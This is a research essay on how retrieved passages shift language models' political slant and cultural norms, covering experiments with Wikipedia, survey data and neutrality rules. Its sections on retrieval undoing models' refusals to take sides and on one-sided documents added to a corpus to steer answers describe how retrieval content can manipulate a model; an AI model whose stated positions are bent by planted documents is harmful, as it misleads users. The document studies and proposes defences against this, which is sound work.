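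Asking the model which passage influenced it is not a reliable check. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find the one that affected the answer most, then asked Llama 70B to identify it. The model did better than guessing among the nine or so documents, but it was right for only 26% of the questions.

### Retrieval can undo refusals

Developers train many models to avoid taking sides on contentious subjects. In the political test by Zhao and colleagues, Gemma refused to choose an answer 89% of the time without retrieval, but 15.5% with one retrieved passage. Mistral's refusal rate fell from 65.5% to zero. The instructions may explain part of the drop, since they told the models to choose the best answer based on the context. Refusals rose again as the number of passages grew, reaching 33.5% for Gemma with five.

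Refusals also make slant harder to measure, because they count as zero. Gemma's political slant seemed to get worse with retrieval, moving from −0.10 to −0.165. But without retrieval it answered only 22 of the 200 questions, and the score implies that about 21 of those answers were liberal and one was conservative. With one passage it answered 169, about 101 of them liberal and 68 conservative. Among the questions it answered, its slant shrank from −0.91 to −0.20. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but by this measure retrieval reduced Gemma's slant.

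Larger commercial models have shown the same behaviour. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) asked nine leading models for their positions on 107 contentious American issues, with and without arguments from ProCon, a website run by *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Without arguments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position 37.8% of the time on legalising abortion, 68.9% on sanctuary cities and 83.3% on gun control. Adding arguments greatly reduced its refusals, even when the prompt contained the same number for each side.

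Declining to take sides is itself a norm that the developer chose. If retrieved passages lead the model to take sides, they have changed how it behaves as well as what it knows. A developer who tests for neutrality only with retrieval switched off could miss this change.

### Do larger models follow text more or less?

Published results seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues found that the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, was more sensitive to the political slant of documents than the 8-billion-parameter version. By the same two-point estimate, its sensitivity was about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the smaller model. They suggest that larger models follow instructions better, including the instruction to use the document.

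Naphade found the reverse. Across ten Llama and Qwen models, the average change in the probability of answering "yes" after reading the documents was roughly

change = 0.180 × size^−0.097

where size is in billions of parameters. This gives 0.18 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion, a fall of a third. Naphade also reports that Llama 70B was about ten times less changeable than DeepSeek's 8B model, but the figures behind that comparison look like changes in the average answer. In an average, moves towards "yes" and moves towards "no" cancel out, so the true difference is probably much smaller.

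Kim and colleagues varied the slant of one document and found that the answers shifted with it, whereas Naphade mostly gave models a nearly even mixture of opposing text. A model that weighs both sides sensibly should hardly change its answer after reading such a mixture. When every document opposed its original answer, Llama 70B changed that answer 62.9% of the time, only slightly less often than the DeepSeek model. So a large model can be sensitive to one-sided text even if its answers change little when the text is mixed.

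A model's answer also depends on what it already knows. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models gave the true answer from memory more often, although this varied greatly between model families. Training after the initial stage reduced Qwen3 models' reliance on memory by an average of 12.7 percentage points, but increased it by 20.9 points in one type of Mistral's Ministral models.

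*That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of factual questions and computer code, also found that larger models' answers matched their own knowledge more closely. But where that knowledge was weak, the researchers could steer larger models towards the supplied text more effectively. The results could be reconciled if larger models are less likely to follow text that contradicts facts they learned well in training, but more likely to follow text when they have no firm answer in memory. Models have no firm answer to many questions of value, but where they have learned a firm opinion, larger models might be less likely to follow text that contradicts it.

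A model's size may matter less than the wording of its prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording the question could change how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points. *Task Matters* (2025) found that irrelevant or misleading passages still affected answers when researchers told the models to rely only on their own knowledge, so telling a model to disregard the text is not a dependable fix. A developer who wants to know how far an assistant will follow Wikipedia has to test that assistant with the prompt it will use.

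### Recent models and one-sided facts

Many of these experiments used old or small models. The best recent evidence comes from *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), in which Yang, Dong and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and four other recent models on 210 controversial questions. They started with 51,898 documents of Wikipedia text from Natural Questions and added up to seven documents per topic that argued for one side. Human reviewers checked 252 of the 588 added documents and judged that all 252 made claims their sources supported.

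The score is the share of answers in favour minus the share against. With Claude Opus 4.8, adding two supportive documents per topic gave a score of 0.12, and adding seven gave 0.37. Seven documents were on average 19% of the argumentative documents on a topic, but the model received only five documents at a time, so all five could be added ones.

| Model | Seven documents in favour | The same, after balancing | Seven documents against | The same, after balancing |
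|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.37 | 0.02 | −0.33 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.37 | 0.06 | −0.42 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.32 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.44 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.31 | 0.04 |

To balance the passages, Yang and colleagues used a small classifier to label each candidate document. The system then chose two in favour, two against and one neutral, and told the model to weigh both sides. With Claude Opus 4.8, balanced passages alone reduced the score from 0.37 to 0.15. The instruction alone, which can't add missing arguments to the prompt, reduced it only to 0.26.

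Fact-checking would not have caught the slant, because the added documents were accurate. It would also miss the slant in a Wikipedia article that covers one party's scandals more thoroughly than the other's, or in sourced edits by well-organised campaigners.

Balancing the retrieved passages this way gives both sides equal space, much as Sanger wants Wikipedia to do. This protects against manipulation, but making the norms representative would require quotas based on a survey instead.

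Retrieved arguments do not always change a recent model's answers. In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue that Triedman and Shmatikov tested, the model had an original position that it took at least 95% of the time. For every model they tested on the full set of issues, there were some issues on which even one-sided arguments made no difference. Arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12.2% more likely to support a ban. On most issues, though, the arguments shifted the models' answers.

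It is less clear how well these results apply to Wikipedia. Only the gender tests by Kim and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues gave models nothing but Wikipedia text, and those tests measured which people the models named, not which norms the models expressed. Yang and colleagues used a corpus based on Wikipedia, but the documents that changed the answers were ones they had added to argue a case. A Wikipedia passage that attributes an argument to its supporters might influence a model less than an essay making the same argument, or more if the model treats an encyclopedia as authoritative. A direct test would give current models real Wikipedia passages on moral questions and vary which passages they see.

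### From the answer to the reader

Slant in an answer matters more if it changes what people think. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

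Some participants read Wikipedia text. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers had asked the model to write as a historian and teacher, from a liberal perspective or from a conservative one. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

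| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. A difference of 0.14 standard deviations is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But the difference came from reading two short texts, and people who rely on a chatbot read many more.

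The result is also somewhat fragile, because Shu and colleagues found no clear difference between the default summaries and Wikipedia among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they looked at each group separately. The liberal summaries moved all three groups to the left by similar amounts, while the conservative ones had a clear effect only on conservatives.

Every participant read one of the four kinds of text, so the experiment can't show which kinds changed readers' opinions. GPT-4o's default summaries may have made readers more liberal, or the Wikipedia text may have made them more conservative. The experiment also didn't involve retrieval, because GPT-4o wasn't working from the Wikipedia text. A group that read GPT-4o's summary of the Wikipedia article would have shown whether grounding removes the difference in readers' opinions, or whether the model reintroduces its own framing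 when it rewrites the text.

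## Whether grounding makes answers fit different cultures

Developers also use retrieval to make a model's answers suit people in different countries. This can mean three separate things. A model might correctly state a culture's norms, for example that people at a family meal in South Korea usually wait for the oldest person to start. It might apply those norms when asked to judge behaviour, answering that many Koreans would find it rude if the youngest guest began first. Or it might write a story about the meal that Koreans would find realistic.

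A model can do one of these without the others. *CultureForest* (2026), for instance, tests whether models can apply norms to a concrete scenario, which is harder than reciting them. None of the three requires the model to adopt the norm.

### A knowledge base that is half Wikipedia

The most complete test of all three is *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, by a team at Google (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025). It compared models that answered unaided with models that first retrieved five passages from a purpose-built knowledge base. The team used three small models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the open model OLMo 2 7B. They also connected Gemini to Google's search engine, which they could not do for the other two.

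The largest part of the knowledge base came from CultureAtlas, a dataset that Fung, Zhao and colleagues built from Wikipedia in *No Culture Left Behind* (2024). They started with articles on subjects such as holidays, dining etiquette and marriage in every country, then followed links up to two steps further. They added versions of the articles in each culture's main language and translated them into English. Of the 907,000 sentences they collected, a language model kept 127,000, or 14%, as general statements about a culture. One of these statements describes how married people in southern China give red envelopes to unmarried people, mostly children, at New Year.

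Fung and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because they believed public editing removes controversy until editors find common ground. This is probably true for customs such as giving red envelopes, but less so for disputed moral subjects, where editors exhaust each other by arguing.

| Part of the knowledge base | What it contains | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureAtlas | Summaries of Wikipedia articles | 239,376 | 51% |
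| Cube | Names of dishes, landmarks and art forms from eight countries | 198,896 | 42% |
| CultureBank | Practices described on TikTok and Reddit | 22,990 | 5% |
| SeeGULL | Stereotypes about nationalities | 6,871 | 1% |

Wikipedia's share of the words must be well above 51%, because each Cube entry is a single short sentence such as "Manihot Esculenta is from Brazilian cuisine". But the Google team used article summaries, not the sentences about norms that Fung and colleagues had picked out. One of the two summaries it prints as examples describes a satirical German political party. About 19% of CultureAtlas entries concern the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's people.

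### Knowledge and judgement

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested knowledge with about 34,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday life in ten countries, taken from a set called BLEnD. Gemini did best with web search and GPT-4o-mini did best with the knowledge base, while OLMo did about as well without retrieval as with the best knowledge-base setting. Across the three models, the best knowledge-base setting averaged 80.5% correct, which was not a clear improvement over no retrieval.

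Search raised Gemini's accuracy on questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%, while the best knowledge-base setting raised it to 62.9%. When asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, the unaided model chose Real Madrid. With search, it chose the correct answer, "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club. It also chose correctly in some knowledge-base settings, although no retrieved passage mentioned the club. A general passage about Ethiopian sport may have made the model less likely to choose a foreign team.

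The team tested judgement with NORMAD, a set of about 2,600 questions on whether a character's behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a particular country, such as greeting every guest individually in Egypt. Gemini again did best with search. GPT-4o-mini did best with the knowledge base when the question named only the country, but unaided when the question also stated the relevant value, such as respect and modesty. Retrieved passages often matched the country but not the situation, or the reverse, so they could distract a model that had already been given the relevant value.

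The team blames its weak results on gaps in the knowledge base and a poor retriever. Another likely reason is that models have already learned much of what Wikipedia contains. When Fung and colleagues asked ChatGPT to tell true CultureAtlas statements from invented ones, it scored 93.1 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing true statements and accepting invented ones. It scored almost as well (92.1) on countries with little online text, such as Laos and Bhutan. Retrieving a statement that the model would already have recognised as true can prompt it to use the norm, but gives it no new information.

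### Stereotypes and stories

In about 4,600 further questions, the model read that a person was, for example, "a fighter" and had to pick the person's nationality from four options or answer that it was unsure. Only "unsure" counted as correct. Unaided Gemini did best of all the combinations, but with web search it chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often.

The knowledge base did not have this effect overall, even though it contained thousands of stereotypes. With its best setting, the three models on average avoided stereotyped answers slightly more often than they did without retrieval. The wording may explain this, because every SeeGULL entry begins "One stereotype of" and so reports a belief without asserting it, whereas web pages often assert stereotypes outright. If so, Wikipedia's practice of attributing opinions could help here too, but the team did not test the wording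 separately.

To test writing, the researchers asked Gemini for stories set in each of the ten countries, such as one about guests of different ages eating together in Mexico. Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were, from 0 to 4, without knowing which method had produced them. Across 2,700 ratings, neither the knowledge base nor search made a detectable difference (*p* = 0.83). The study was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a small-to-medium effect, but it could have missed a very small one.

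With either kind of retrieval, the Mexican story named many more specific dishes and games, but such details evidently aren't enough to make a story seem written by someone who knows the place. Search sometimes led Gemini to summarise facts instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings, so a version that reliably told stories might have done better.

*Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar gap between values and writing in models that did not use retrieval. It tested whether models wrote similar stories for countries with similar values. The correlation was slightly positive with one set of values data and slightly negative with another. Both results come from models that are now old, and models that write better might make better use of what they retrieve.

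### Retrieving the norm for the situation

Newer work suggests that finding the norm that applies is a large part of the problem. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write down the norms relevant to a request, then gave those norms to a smaller model that wrote the answer. If a user asks for sunscreen advice, for example, the first model might add that people in the country in question expect modest clothing. For comparison, they skipped the first model and instead retrieved three statements from its training data, either by matching words or by comparing embeddings.

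They scored the answers on two sets of questions. "Mentions" is the percentage of answers with at least one norm that matched the reference. "Precision" is the average percentage of an answer's norms that matched.

| What the answering model received | SafeWorld: mentions | SafeWorld: precision | CultureBank: mentions | CultureBank: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 |
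| Statements retrieved by words | 50.9 | 30.8 | 45.3 | 13.5 |
| Statements retrieved by embeddings | 49.1 | 27.8 | 50.1 | 15.4 |
| Norms from an untrained generator | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 |
| Norms from the trained generator | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 |

Retrieved statements worsened all of these scores. But the collection had only 610 norms from 124 countries and regions, about five each, so it usually can't have included the right one. The result is more a warning against retrieving from a sparse collection than against retrieval in general. The norms came from a dataset built partly on CultureAtlas, so some of them probably began as Wikipedia sentences.

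On SafeWorld, most of the benefit came from asking a model to write out the norms first. Two people checked 200 of the answers and scored them for mentions. Answers scored 75% with help from an untrained generator that had seen three examples, 73% with help from the trained generator, and 51% with no help. The generator had more than twice as many parameters as the answering model, which may account for some of the gain.

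### Retrieving people instead of articles

In *ValuesRAG*, Seo, Yuan and Bu (2025) built a different kind of corpus for a model to search, using data from 97,221 respondents to the World Values Survey. The survey has asked people around the world about family, religion, politics and morality since 1981. Its seventh wave covered 66 countries and used random samples that represent each country's adults, according to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024).

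1. A language model reads a respondent's answers to 207 of the survey's 259 value questions, writes a summary for each of 13 topics, and combines these into one description of the person's values.
2. It writes a second description of the person's age, sex, education, religion, class and other circumstances.
3. To predict how a new person would answer a question, an embedder compares that person's circumstances with those of every respondent and picks the 100 most similar.
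4. A second model ranks the 100 again and keeps the best three.
5. GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 1.5 Flash reads the new person's circumstances and the three descriptions, reasons step by step and answers as that person.

The retriever therefore searches for similar people, not for passages about the question. Seo and colleagues tested the method on six other surveys, with these results for GPT-4o-mini (percentage of answers predicted correctly):

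| Survey | No information | Five example answers | Person's circumstances | Circumstances and examples | ValuesRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 55.7 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| United States | 60.3 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 72.9 | 77.8 |
| China | 40.2 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 50.5 | 53.9 |
| India | 61.1 | 58.0 | 61.6 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Latin America | 42.0 | 42.2 | 47.4 | 44.1 | 50.3 |
| Africa | 39.2 | 42.6 | 55.6 | 53.1 | 59.5 |
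| Average | 49.7 | 51.2 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 62.0 |

ValuesRAG came first in every region. The three retrieved descriptions added an average of 4.3 percentage points over knowing only the person's circumstances. The gain for Gemini was 3.2 points. Using ten descriptions instead of three lowered GPT-4o-mini's average to 60.7%.

The absolute figures are less impressive. Seo and colleagues reduced every answer to one side or the other of the scale's midpoint, so random guessing would be right half the time, and the 50.3% accuracy in Latin America is no better than that. This method also ignores how far a prediction is from the actual answer. On a scale from 1 to 10, predicting 6 for someone who answered 10 counts as correct, but predicting 5 for someone who answered 6 does not.

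A harder comparison would be to predict that everyone in a region gives the more common answer to each question. That would score at least 50% on every question, and if 65% of people typically gave the more common answer, it would beat ValuesRAG's average. Seo and colleagues don't include this baseline, so it is unclear how much the method has learned about individuals.

### What each corpus can supply

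The survey's main advantage is its sampling. It has about 1,470 respondents per country, which gives a margin of error of roughly 2.6 percentage points for a simple random sample that splits evenly between two answers. An encyclopedia has no comparable margin of error because its editors and sources weren't chosen at random. Both also come disproportionately from rich countries. Only the survey measures how common each norm is in a population, which matters if the aim is to represent norms in those proportions.

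The survey's coverage is much coarser than CultureAtlas's, though. A group that makes up 1% of a country would have about 15 people in a sample of 1,500, too few to support many conclusions. CultureAtlas has entries on 2,557 ethnic and linguistic groups, and on many countries that the latest wave of the survey missed. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) describes the survey as representing a country's mainstream views rather than all its views. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), which used the survey together with its European counterpart, notes that some scholars doubt that answers from different countries mean the same thing.

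A survey answer also comes without reasons. About 89% of Americans call family very important in their lives, but that figure doesn't help someone deciding whether to move abroad and leave an ageing parent. An encyclopedia article can set out the arguments, the law and the religious teaching. ValuesRAG's descriptions don't supply reasons either. In one of the paper's examples, the system must predict whether a 63-year-old American Protestant thinks premarital sex is wrong. The printed descriptions of similar men mention family, tolerance, faith and moderation in politics, but nothing about sex, so the model has to guess how those values relate to the question.

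Editors can update a Wikipedia article at any time, while each country takes part in the survey only once per wave. In July 2026, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) still used the 2017–2022 wave as the latest available, though some of that wave's answers were nine years old. But even an article edited today may take its only figure for public opinion from the same survey, or from an older one.

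Wikipedia covers far more subjects than 259 questions, but it may not cover more norms. Fung and colleagues discarded 86% of the sentences even from pages they had found through cultural topics. *CORAL* (2026), a system that answers cultural questions by searching Wikipedia in several languages, improved accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but its developers warn that encyclopedias may underrepresent informal norms and knowledge that people pass on locally.

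### The person and the average

Survey retrieval risks stereotyping users, a danger that an encyclopedia mostly avoids. To use ValuesRAG in a chatbot, a developer would need to know or guess each user's age, sex, religion and class, and the system would then treat the user as a blend of three people with similar demographics. Three people, like three passages, can easily miss a minority view. A view held by 30% of such people would be absent from about 34% of random draws of three. Seo and colleagues warn that matching people by demographics can reinforce stereotypes and the boundaries between groups.

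Their own data show that such matching can reveal little. In a separate test on the World Values Survey, they gave GPT-4o-mini a description of a respondent's values, based on that person's answers to the 207 questions, and asked it to predict the remaining answers. It was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.5% when it was given only the person's circumstances. A user who wants answers that fit their values would do better to state them, though the model would still often guess wrong.

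Training a model on survey answers can make the averaging worse. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on answers from the same survey and then had them answer as people from 14 countries. After training, the models' answers matched the real ones better, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but differed less between people from different countries. On a measure of this difference, the models' scores fell from at least 17.5 to below 11, while real respondents score 37.9. When asked how often they attend religious services, the trained models concentrated on the most common answer, which only 39% of people had given.

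Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so it need not cause the same collapse, but the way researchers score it can still favour the majority. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) had models turn five survey answers per topic into written norms for each of 18 countries, then put these norms in the prompt. The best model's score rose from 65.6 to 68.2 out of 100 when the norms came from the most common answers alone, but only to 65.9 when the researchers supplied all the answers in order of popularity. The researchers had defined the correct answer as the majority's, so giving weight to minority views could lower a model's score but not raise it, though they describe the extra answers as a possible source of noise.

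An encyclopedia article describes a culture without assuming the reader belongs to it, and the reader can disagree with the description. But the article can still overgeneralize, as in "Indonesians value family duty," which treats millions of people as if they all held the same value.

### The comparison nobody has made

No study appears to have compared a model's answers to the same value questions when the model is given Wikipedia passages and when it is given survey data. Comparing the Google team's results with those of Seo and colleagues can't replace such a study, because the two teams used different questions and measured different things.

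The closest work concerns training on Wikipedia rather than retrieving from it. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) studied two early language models, mBERT and XLM, trained on Wikipedia in about 100 languages. They turned survey questions into sentences with a blank, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", and measured whether the model rated "important" or "unimportant" as more likely. They did this in 13 languages, each standing for one country, and compared the models' ranking of the countries with the World Values Survey's. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and those for ethical values were 0.04 and −0.02.

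Arora and colleagues suggest that one cause may be that Wikipedia's editors don't represent their countries, but the result is weak evidence for that. With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the test would miss a moderate relationship. The two models' rankings also differed, with a correlation of 0.09 on religious values, although both models had learned from Wikipedia. The rankings evidently depended heavily on the models and not just on the encyclopedia.

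Researchers could directly measure the values expressed in Wikipedia's text. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) did this for Reddit. A program estimated how much weight posts in each American state's forums gave to tradition, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.63 with how religious the states are. The same method would show whether, for example, the Indonesian and German Wikipedias differ in the ways that Indonesians and Germans do, but not what a model does with the articles.

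For that, an experiment could take 50 value questions and a dozen countries whose language editions vary in size. It would ask current models to estimate how adults in each country divide on each question, after giving them one of the following, all of about the same length:

- nothing except the country's name
- passages from the English Wikipedia
- passages from the edition in the country's main language
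- survey results on related questions, but not on the question itself
- both Wikipedia passages and survey results
- Wikipedia passages about a different country

The survey results must leave out the question being tested, or the model could copy the answer. The passages about a different country would show whether relevant content matters or whether any text changes the answer. The second is plausible because a general passage on sport seemed to help with the Ethiopian football question.

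Researchers would then compare each estimate with a survey carried out after the models were trained, so the models could not have memorised it. They could measure the gap by total variation distance, as in the smacking example. With 1,000 respondents per country, sampling error would account for only about 0.01 of that distance.

This measure would favour the survey corpus, since it rewards correct proportions and doesn't assess reasons. A second part should therefore have the models answer the same questions as if a user in that country had asked for advice. Randomly chosen local people, not only those who work as online raters, would judge whether each answer described their society accurately, gave the reasons people there would give, and allowed for disagreement with the majority. Wikipedia could do better on this part even if the survey corpus did better on the first.

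## Giving models the editing rules instead of the articles

A developer can also give a model Wikipedia's neutrality rule as an instruction, without the articles. The model then gets a procedure from Wikipedia and its norms from elsewhere. The rule can apply even to questions no article covers, such as how frank to be with a friend whose business is failing.

AI companies already write rules of this kind. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic trains its Claude models for "political even-handedness", which means analyzing competing views with equal depth and quality. This standard is closer to Sanger's equal space than to Wikipedia's due weight.

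### Recognising a biased sentence

To follow the neutrality rule, a model has to detect when a sentence breaks it. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested this with edits from 2004 to 2019 in which Wikipedia editors had judged a passage biased and rewritten it. They asked GPT-4 (a January 2024 version), ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium to classify 300 passages, half of them biased and half already corrected.

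Some prompts contained no definition of neutrality, some listed the policy's main principles, and some focused on biased wording. Each came with and without ten examples. Average accuracy was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 reached 63% with the policy's principles and no examples, and 64% after the researchers added worked explanations to a prompt. None of the three models did significantly better with the policy than without it.

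The models also made different mistakes. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral-Medium called too many of them neutral. A developer who gives the same rule to two models may therefore get two different standards of neutrality.

All three models seemed to rely heavily on loaded words. When one passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, GPT-4 classed this as an opinion stated as fact, although the passage attributed the word to the advertisement. This is a serious mistake for a model that takes its values from the rule, because attribution distinguishes reporting a norm from asserting it.

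A perfect score was unrealistic because each label came from a single editor and the models received the passage without the rest of the article. In an earlier study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, people could pick out the biased word in an edit only 37% of the time. The test covered only wording. Applying due weight is probably harder, since it requires knowledge of which views appear in reliable sources and how prominent each one is.

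### Correcting one

Ashkinaze and colleagues then had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased passages and compared the words it removed with the words the editor had removed:

recall = words both removed / words the editor removed

precision = words both removed / words the model removed

If an editor deletes only "unfortunately" and the model deletes that word and three others, recall is 100% and precision is 25%. GPT-4 averaged 79% recall and 37% precision. Not counting common words such as "the", GPT-4 added or removed about 14 words per passage, compared with about four for the editors. It mostly added words, whereas the editors mostly deleted them. The prompt that told GPT-4 to change as little as possible raised precision to 47% but lowered recall to 67%.

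The researchers showed both versions to 147 American crowdworkers without saying which was which. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's version as the more neutral about 70% of the time and as the more fluent about 61% of the time. In a pilot that also let people call the two equally neutral, they did so in 21% of cases but still chose GPT-4's version more often than the other.

### Why readers and editors disagree

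Editors have reasons to change little, because someone has to check each added phrase and a volunteer whose sentence is completely rewritten may stop contributing. A crowdworker who compares two versions of an isolated sentence has neither the article nor its sources, so they can judge little except how neutral each version sounds.

GPT-4 is good at sounding neutral. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that its grammatical and stylistic changes influenced the crowdworkers, since developers use human ratings to train such models to write text that people like. When two of the researchers checked 48 rewrites, the most common needless additions were hedges and mentions of another side.

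Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and users saw them as more neutral. But under Wikipedia's policy, hedging an undisputed fact is a mistake. A developer who trains a model on users' approval could therefore make it follow that policy less closely even as users rate it more neutral.

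Editors aren't always right either. One passage said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", a stronger claim, while one of GPT-4's versions said "claims to treat", which is arguably closer to the neutrality policy. Still, editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) complained that model-written text often breaks that policy, and they rewrote it heavily before using it.

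### Newer models and extra training

The models in these experiments are old, and later work shows that the policy can help a great deal with correction. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, took 107 sentences from the noticeboard where editors discuss neutrality disputes. They split the roughly 15,000-word policy into more than 100 small rules, each with a condition and an action, and measured how often two newer models fixed the neutrality problems in the sentences.

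| What the model received | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Parts of the policy most similar to the sentence (best result) | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| All the rules | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Only the rules that DeepSeek-V4 judged applicable | 68.2% | 64.5% |

Giving DeepSeek-V4 all the rules almost doubled its success rate. Selecting the applicable rules led to success on only five more of the 107 sentences, so that improvement is less certain. Searching the policy by similarity worked less well because the right rule may share few words with the sentence. For example, for a sentence that calls Hamas a "militant organization", the search returned advice on describing political movements instead of the rule about attributing disputed descriptions. A language model scored the results, and two people who checked 40 cases ranked the methods in the same order.

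Editors had already flagged all 107 sentences, so the study does not show whether newer models are better at finding bias themselves. Vlahos and colleagues got similar ratings with and without a definition in the prompt, so current models may still judge neutrality mostly by standards they learned in training.

Developers can also train a model on the rule. In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) trained PaLM 2, an older Google model, using 300 rated answers about controversial American topics. With neither training nor a written instruction, about 40% of the model's answers were neutral. The instruction alone raised this to about 80%, and adding training raised it to 99%. Another Google model classified the answers, and it matched human labels 95% of the time.

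However, PaLM 2 learned a slightly different kind of neutrality from Wikipedia's. The team wanted to reduce polarisation, so it allowed widespread moral positions the same standing as peer-reviewed studies. It also left out topics on which scientists agree. Hoffmann and colleagues say they did not settle whose perspectives a model should include or which definition of neutrality is best. Their result suggests that teaching a model a definition is now fairly easy, so choosing the definition matters more.

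### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, would let the people in a dispute judge whether an answer is neutral. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes "maximum equal approval", which means that a model should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their view, with the same percentage approving on each side. People can approve of an answer without agreeing with the other side or preferring that answer to all others. Stray presents this as a numerical version of Wikipedia's policy, which aims for text that all the major participants can accept as an accurate account of their views.

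Let *s₁*(*y*) and *s₂*(*y*) be the two sides' approval of answer *y*. The procedure has two steps:

1. Discard any answer if another one scores at least as high with both sides and higher with one of them. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier.
2. From the frontier, choose the answer with the smallest gap, |*s₁* − *s₂*|.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Participants stated their own position on an issue and then said how far they approved of an answer, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). These are the average scores for three kinds of answer:

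| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. If these were three answers to one question, Grok's would drop out in the first step, because both sides prefer the balanced one. A rule based only on the gap could not have separated those two. The balanced answer then beats GPT-5.4's default answer because its gap is smaller. Stray and colleagues made this comparison for each issue with eight kinds of answer. The balanced one won on 60% of the issues, and no other kind won on more than 15%.

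A score of 0.69 is an average rating, not the share of people who approved. "Agree" counts as 0.75, so the average participant fell a little short of agreeing. Answers written entirely for one side scored about 0.06 higher with that side, on average, than the balanced answer did, which is a surprisingly small difference. The difference was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval was 0.26 lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side.

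Equal approval differs as a goal from representative norms because it gives a side with 10% of the population as much weight as one with 90%. Stray and colleagues defend this as a way to protect minorities and keep everyone using the same source of information. They add that a developer could instead aim for approval in proportion to each side's size.

### Where equal approval runs into trouble

Disputes often have more than two sides. In the hypothetical country that splits 60/30/10 on eating meat, suppose two answers get these approval rates:

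| Answer | Acceptable (60%) | Depends on the animals' lives (30%) | Wrong (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| B | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The way a developer counts sides can change which answer wins, even if nobody's opinion changes. If the developer treats everyone with an objection as one side, A's approval on that side is (3 × 70 + 30) / 4, or 60%. A then beats B on both sides, by 70% to 55% and by 60% to 55%. If the developer counts three sides, A no longer beats B on every side, and B wins because its approval is equal across them.

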